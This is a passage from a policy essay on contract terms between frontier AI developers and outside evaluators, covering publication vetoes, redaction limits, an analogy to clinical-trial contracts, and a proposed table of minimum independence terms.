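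American policy remains voluntary, and some of it is secret. The White House finished a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so evaluators could not borrow its terms. That month President Trump asked leading developers to practise "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and ABC News reports that the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. The September pledges by Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives did lead to signed agreements, but "employee-like access" describes how an evaluator should be treated and leaves the terms to each company.

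A law that requires evaluation without fixing any terms could do some harm, because a developer that can choose its evaluator has a reason to prefer one that accepts a veto over publication. Legislators should therefore introduce the evaluation requirement and the publication terms together. They could borrow the German plan for clinical trials, under which standard clauses apply unless both sides agree otherwise, but make the publication terms mandatory. If those terms could be waived, a developer would ask every evaluator to waive them.

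Because legislation is slow, a statute that describes access in detail could be out of date by the time it takes effect. It would be better to put the publication terms in the statute and let a regulator update the access requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes building audit requirements into public procurement, and a government agency could insist on the terms of the audit before it buys a model. This would reach only developers that want government business, which includes most of the large American ones. Rules in different countries could still conflict, and Hurel and colleagues warn against contradictory requirements for evaluators that work across borders.

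### Developers need evaluators less than drug companies need hospitals

A drug company needs many hospitals to find enough patients, and it loses access to the patients of any hospital that rejects its contract. The lawyers who wrote the ACTA represented institutions the companies needed, which must have made compromise easier. An AI developer rarely needs any particular evaluator, so an evaluator that rejects an approval right may lose the work to one that accepts it.

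Evaluators could strengthen their bargaining position by refusing vetoes together. If METR, Apollo Research and a few other well-known organisations all declined to work under a veto, a developer would have to accept their terms, hire a less credible evaluator, or launch without an outside evaluation. But a newcomer with three months of funding left would have a strong reason to accept the veto. Competition law might also limit how far evaluators, particularly commercial ones, could coordinate.

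AI models also launch on a faster timescale than drugs. Under the ACTA, a company's review and patent delay can last 90 days in total, which hardly matters for a drug that took ten years to develop. Ninety days after an AI launch, millions of people may have used the model and the developer may be preparing its successor, so a template for AI would need much shorter review periods. But saving three weeks on a contract matters more in AI evaluation than in clinical research, because an evaluator may have only four weeks between the first usable version of a model and its launch.

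The ACTA's best protection for publication is also hard to copy directly. It prevents a sponsor from removing the trial's own results as confidential information. In AI evaluation, the result itself may be dangerous or commercially sensitive, such as a working jailbreak or a measurement of how quickly a company's research is accelerating. A template could protect the conclusion and let the developer remove the details needed to reproduce it. For example, a report could say that a safeguard failed in most attempts but omit the successful prompts, which would help attackers far more. This distinction works less well for commercial secrets, because a rival may learn something useful from the conclusion alone. METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows that a developer can accept that risk, at least when it is allowed to redact the evidence.

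Finally, faster contracting won't get a developer to agree to testing that it doesn't want and has no legal duty to accept. A template would make this reluctance easier to see, though. A developer can plausibly blame delays on contract negotiations when every contract is written from scratch, but this is much less plausible if its competitors have all signed the same six-page template.

### How a template could make the veto normal

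If developers write the template, they will start from their own contracts, and the services contract that OpenAI excerpted in 2025 requires written approval for every publication. A small evaluator without a lawyer would probably sign. An evaluator that wanted more freedom would have to justify departing from the "industry standard". The reform might still look like a success, because negotiations are quickest when evaluators accept every term.

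Nobody has proposed such a template, but developers already write guidance on evaluation together. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes its member companies' practices for using outside assessments "where appropriate". If a company decides what is appropriate, it also decides whether any assessment happens. That wording is acceptable in a description of current practice, but it would be a poor basis for a contract meant to protect evaluators from the same companies.

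Even well-meant security advice could make a template favour developers. The contractual controls that Hurel and colleagues list include data destruction, breach notices and a duty to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. Only one item, a liability waiver or safe harbour for good-faith research, clearly protects the evaluator. Because the paper is about security, the list has nothing on publication, and a drafter who used it as an outline would leave publication out of the contract. The paper also recommends "IP non-compete clauses". A broadly worded one might stop an evaluator from testing a rival developer's model, which would defeat the purpose of a template for several developers.

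Developers should still help write the template, because they won't use one that ignores their concerns. Like the ACTA's drafters, the two sides could reuse wording from earlier negotiations. In AI, they could draw on the autumn 2026 agreements, in which Anthropic and OpenAI accepted redaction without a veto. Drafters who started from these agreements instead of the 2025 contract would already have the most important concession.

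### A minimum set of independence terms

The terms below would let a developer protect its secrets and leave the evaluator free to state its conclusions. The first three build on terms in the autumn agreements, and most of the others follow proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing* or AEF-1. The time limits are illustrative.

| Subject | Minimum term | Likely objection from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer has ten working days to comment on a draft, and silence counts as consent | Ten days is too short during a launch |
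| Redaction | The developer may remove only listed kinds of secret, must give a reason each time, and may not remove a conclusion | Nobody can list every secret in advance |
| Disclosure | The evaluator may describe refusals, limits and important redactions, and publish the contract apart from prices and security measures | A description of a gap may reveal what is missing |
| Methods | The evaluator chooses its tests, and the developer does not keep them or train on them | The developer needs logs to detect misuse |
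| Money and access | Neither payment nor access depends on the findings, and an evaluator whose access ends early may still publish | A company must be free to decide whom it lets in |
| Disputes | An outside mediator who has signed an NDA decides within ten working days | An outsider should not decide what is secret |
| Urgent danger | The evaluator may warn a named public authority without permission | The authority may leak the information or overreact |

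Ten working days should be enough for a developer to review most reports, since OpenAI needed at most five days in November 2025 to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A 300-page assessment might reasonably take longer. Setting a deadline matters more than its exact length, because without one a developer with a right to comment could block publication by withholding its comments.

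Developers have a stronger case for keeping logs. An evaluator, or an intruder using the evaluator's account, could misuse a helpful-only model, and a developer that keeps no records might never find out. Encrypted logs that neither side could open alone would help. The developer could investigate a suspected breach with the consent of the evaluator or the mediator, but could not read the test questions without it.

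Lawyers may object to the whole set of terms. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicts more congressional oversight in the coming year and urges clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. A signed promise not to interfere with evaluators is one such commitment, and a congressional committee could later quote it back to the company. But the firm also advises companies to make sure their commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators, which gives developers a reason to accept the terms. A developer that calls its evaluators independent would have trouble explaining a contract that let it suppress their reports.

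An outside mediator may be the hardest term to obtain, because the developer would have to trust the mediator's judgement about its most valuable secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* offers a partial substitute. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, a practice with precedents in financial auditing. In its report, the auditor would count the missing records against the company's claim instead of treating them as neutral. No mediator would need to see the secrets, but the evaluator would need enough confidence to draw the inference and a contract that lets it publish the result.

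Payment is difficult because an evaluator may have too few potential clients to avoid relying heavily on each one. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as too important once it provides 10 or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator whose only income was equal fees from five developers would get 20% from each. It would need seven to fall below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. The paper accepts that AI might need a higher limit for this reason, and urges research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they examine. Until there is such a method, a template can realistically ensure only that the fee won't depend on the findings.

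Some developers might respond to these terms by refusing all outside evaluation. This would be a real loss, since an evaluator working under a veto can still find a dangerous fault and persuade the company to fix it. Evaluators could keep doing this work if both sides called it private advice. The developer would get the expertise but could not cite the work as an independent evaluation in its system card. METR's first pilots with GPT-4 and Claude would have counted as advice because METR had no right to disclose its findings to outsiders, and so would most of Goodfire's work at OpenAI.
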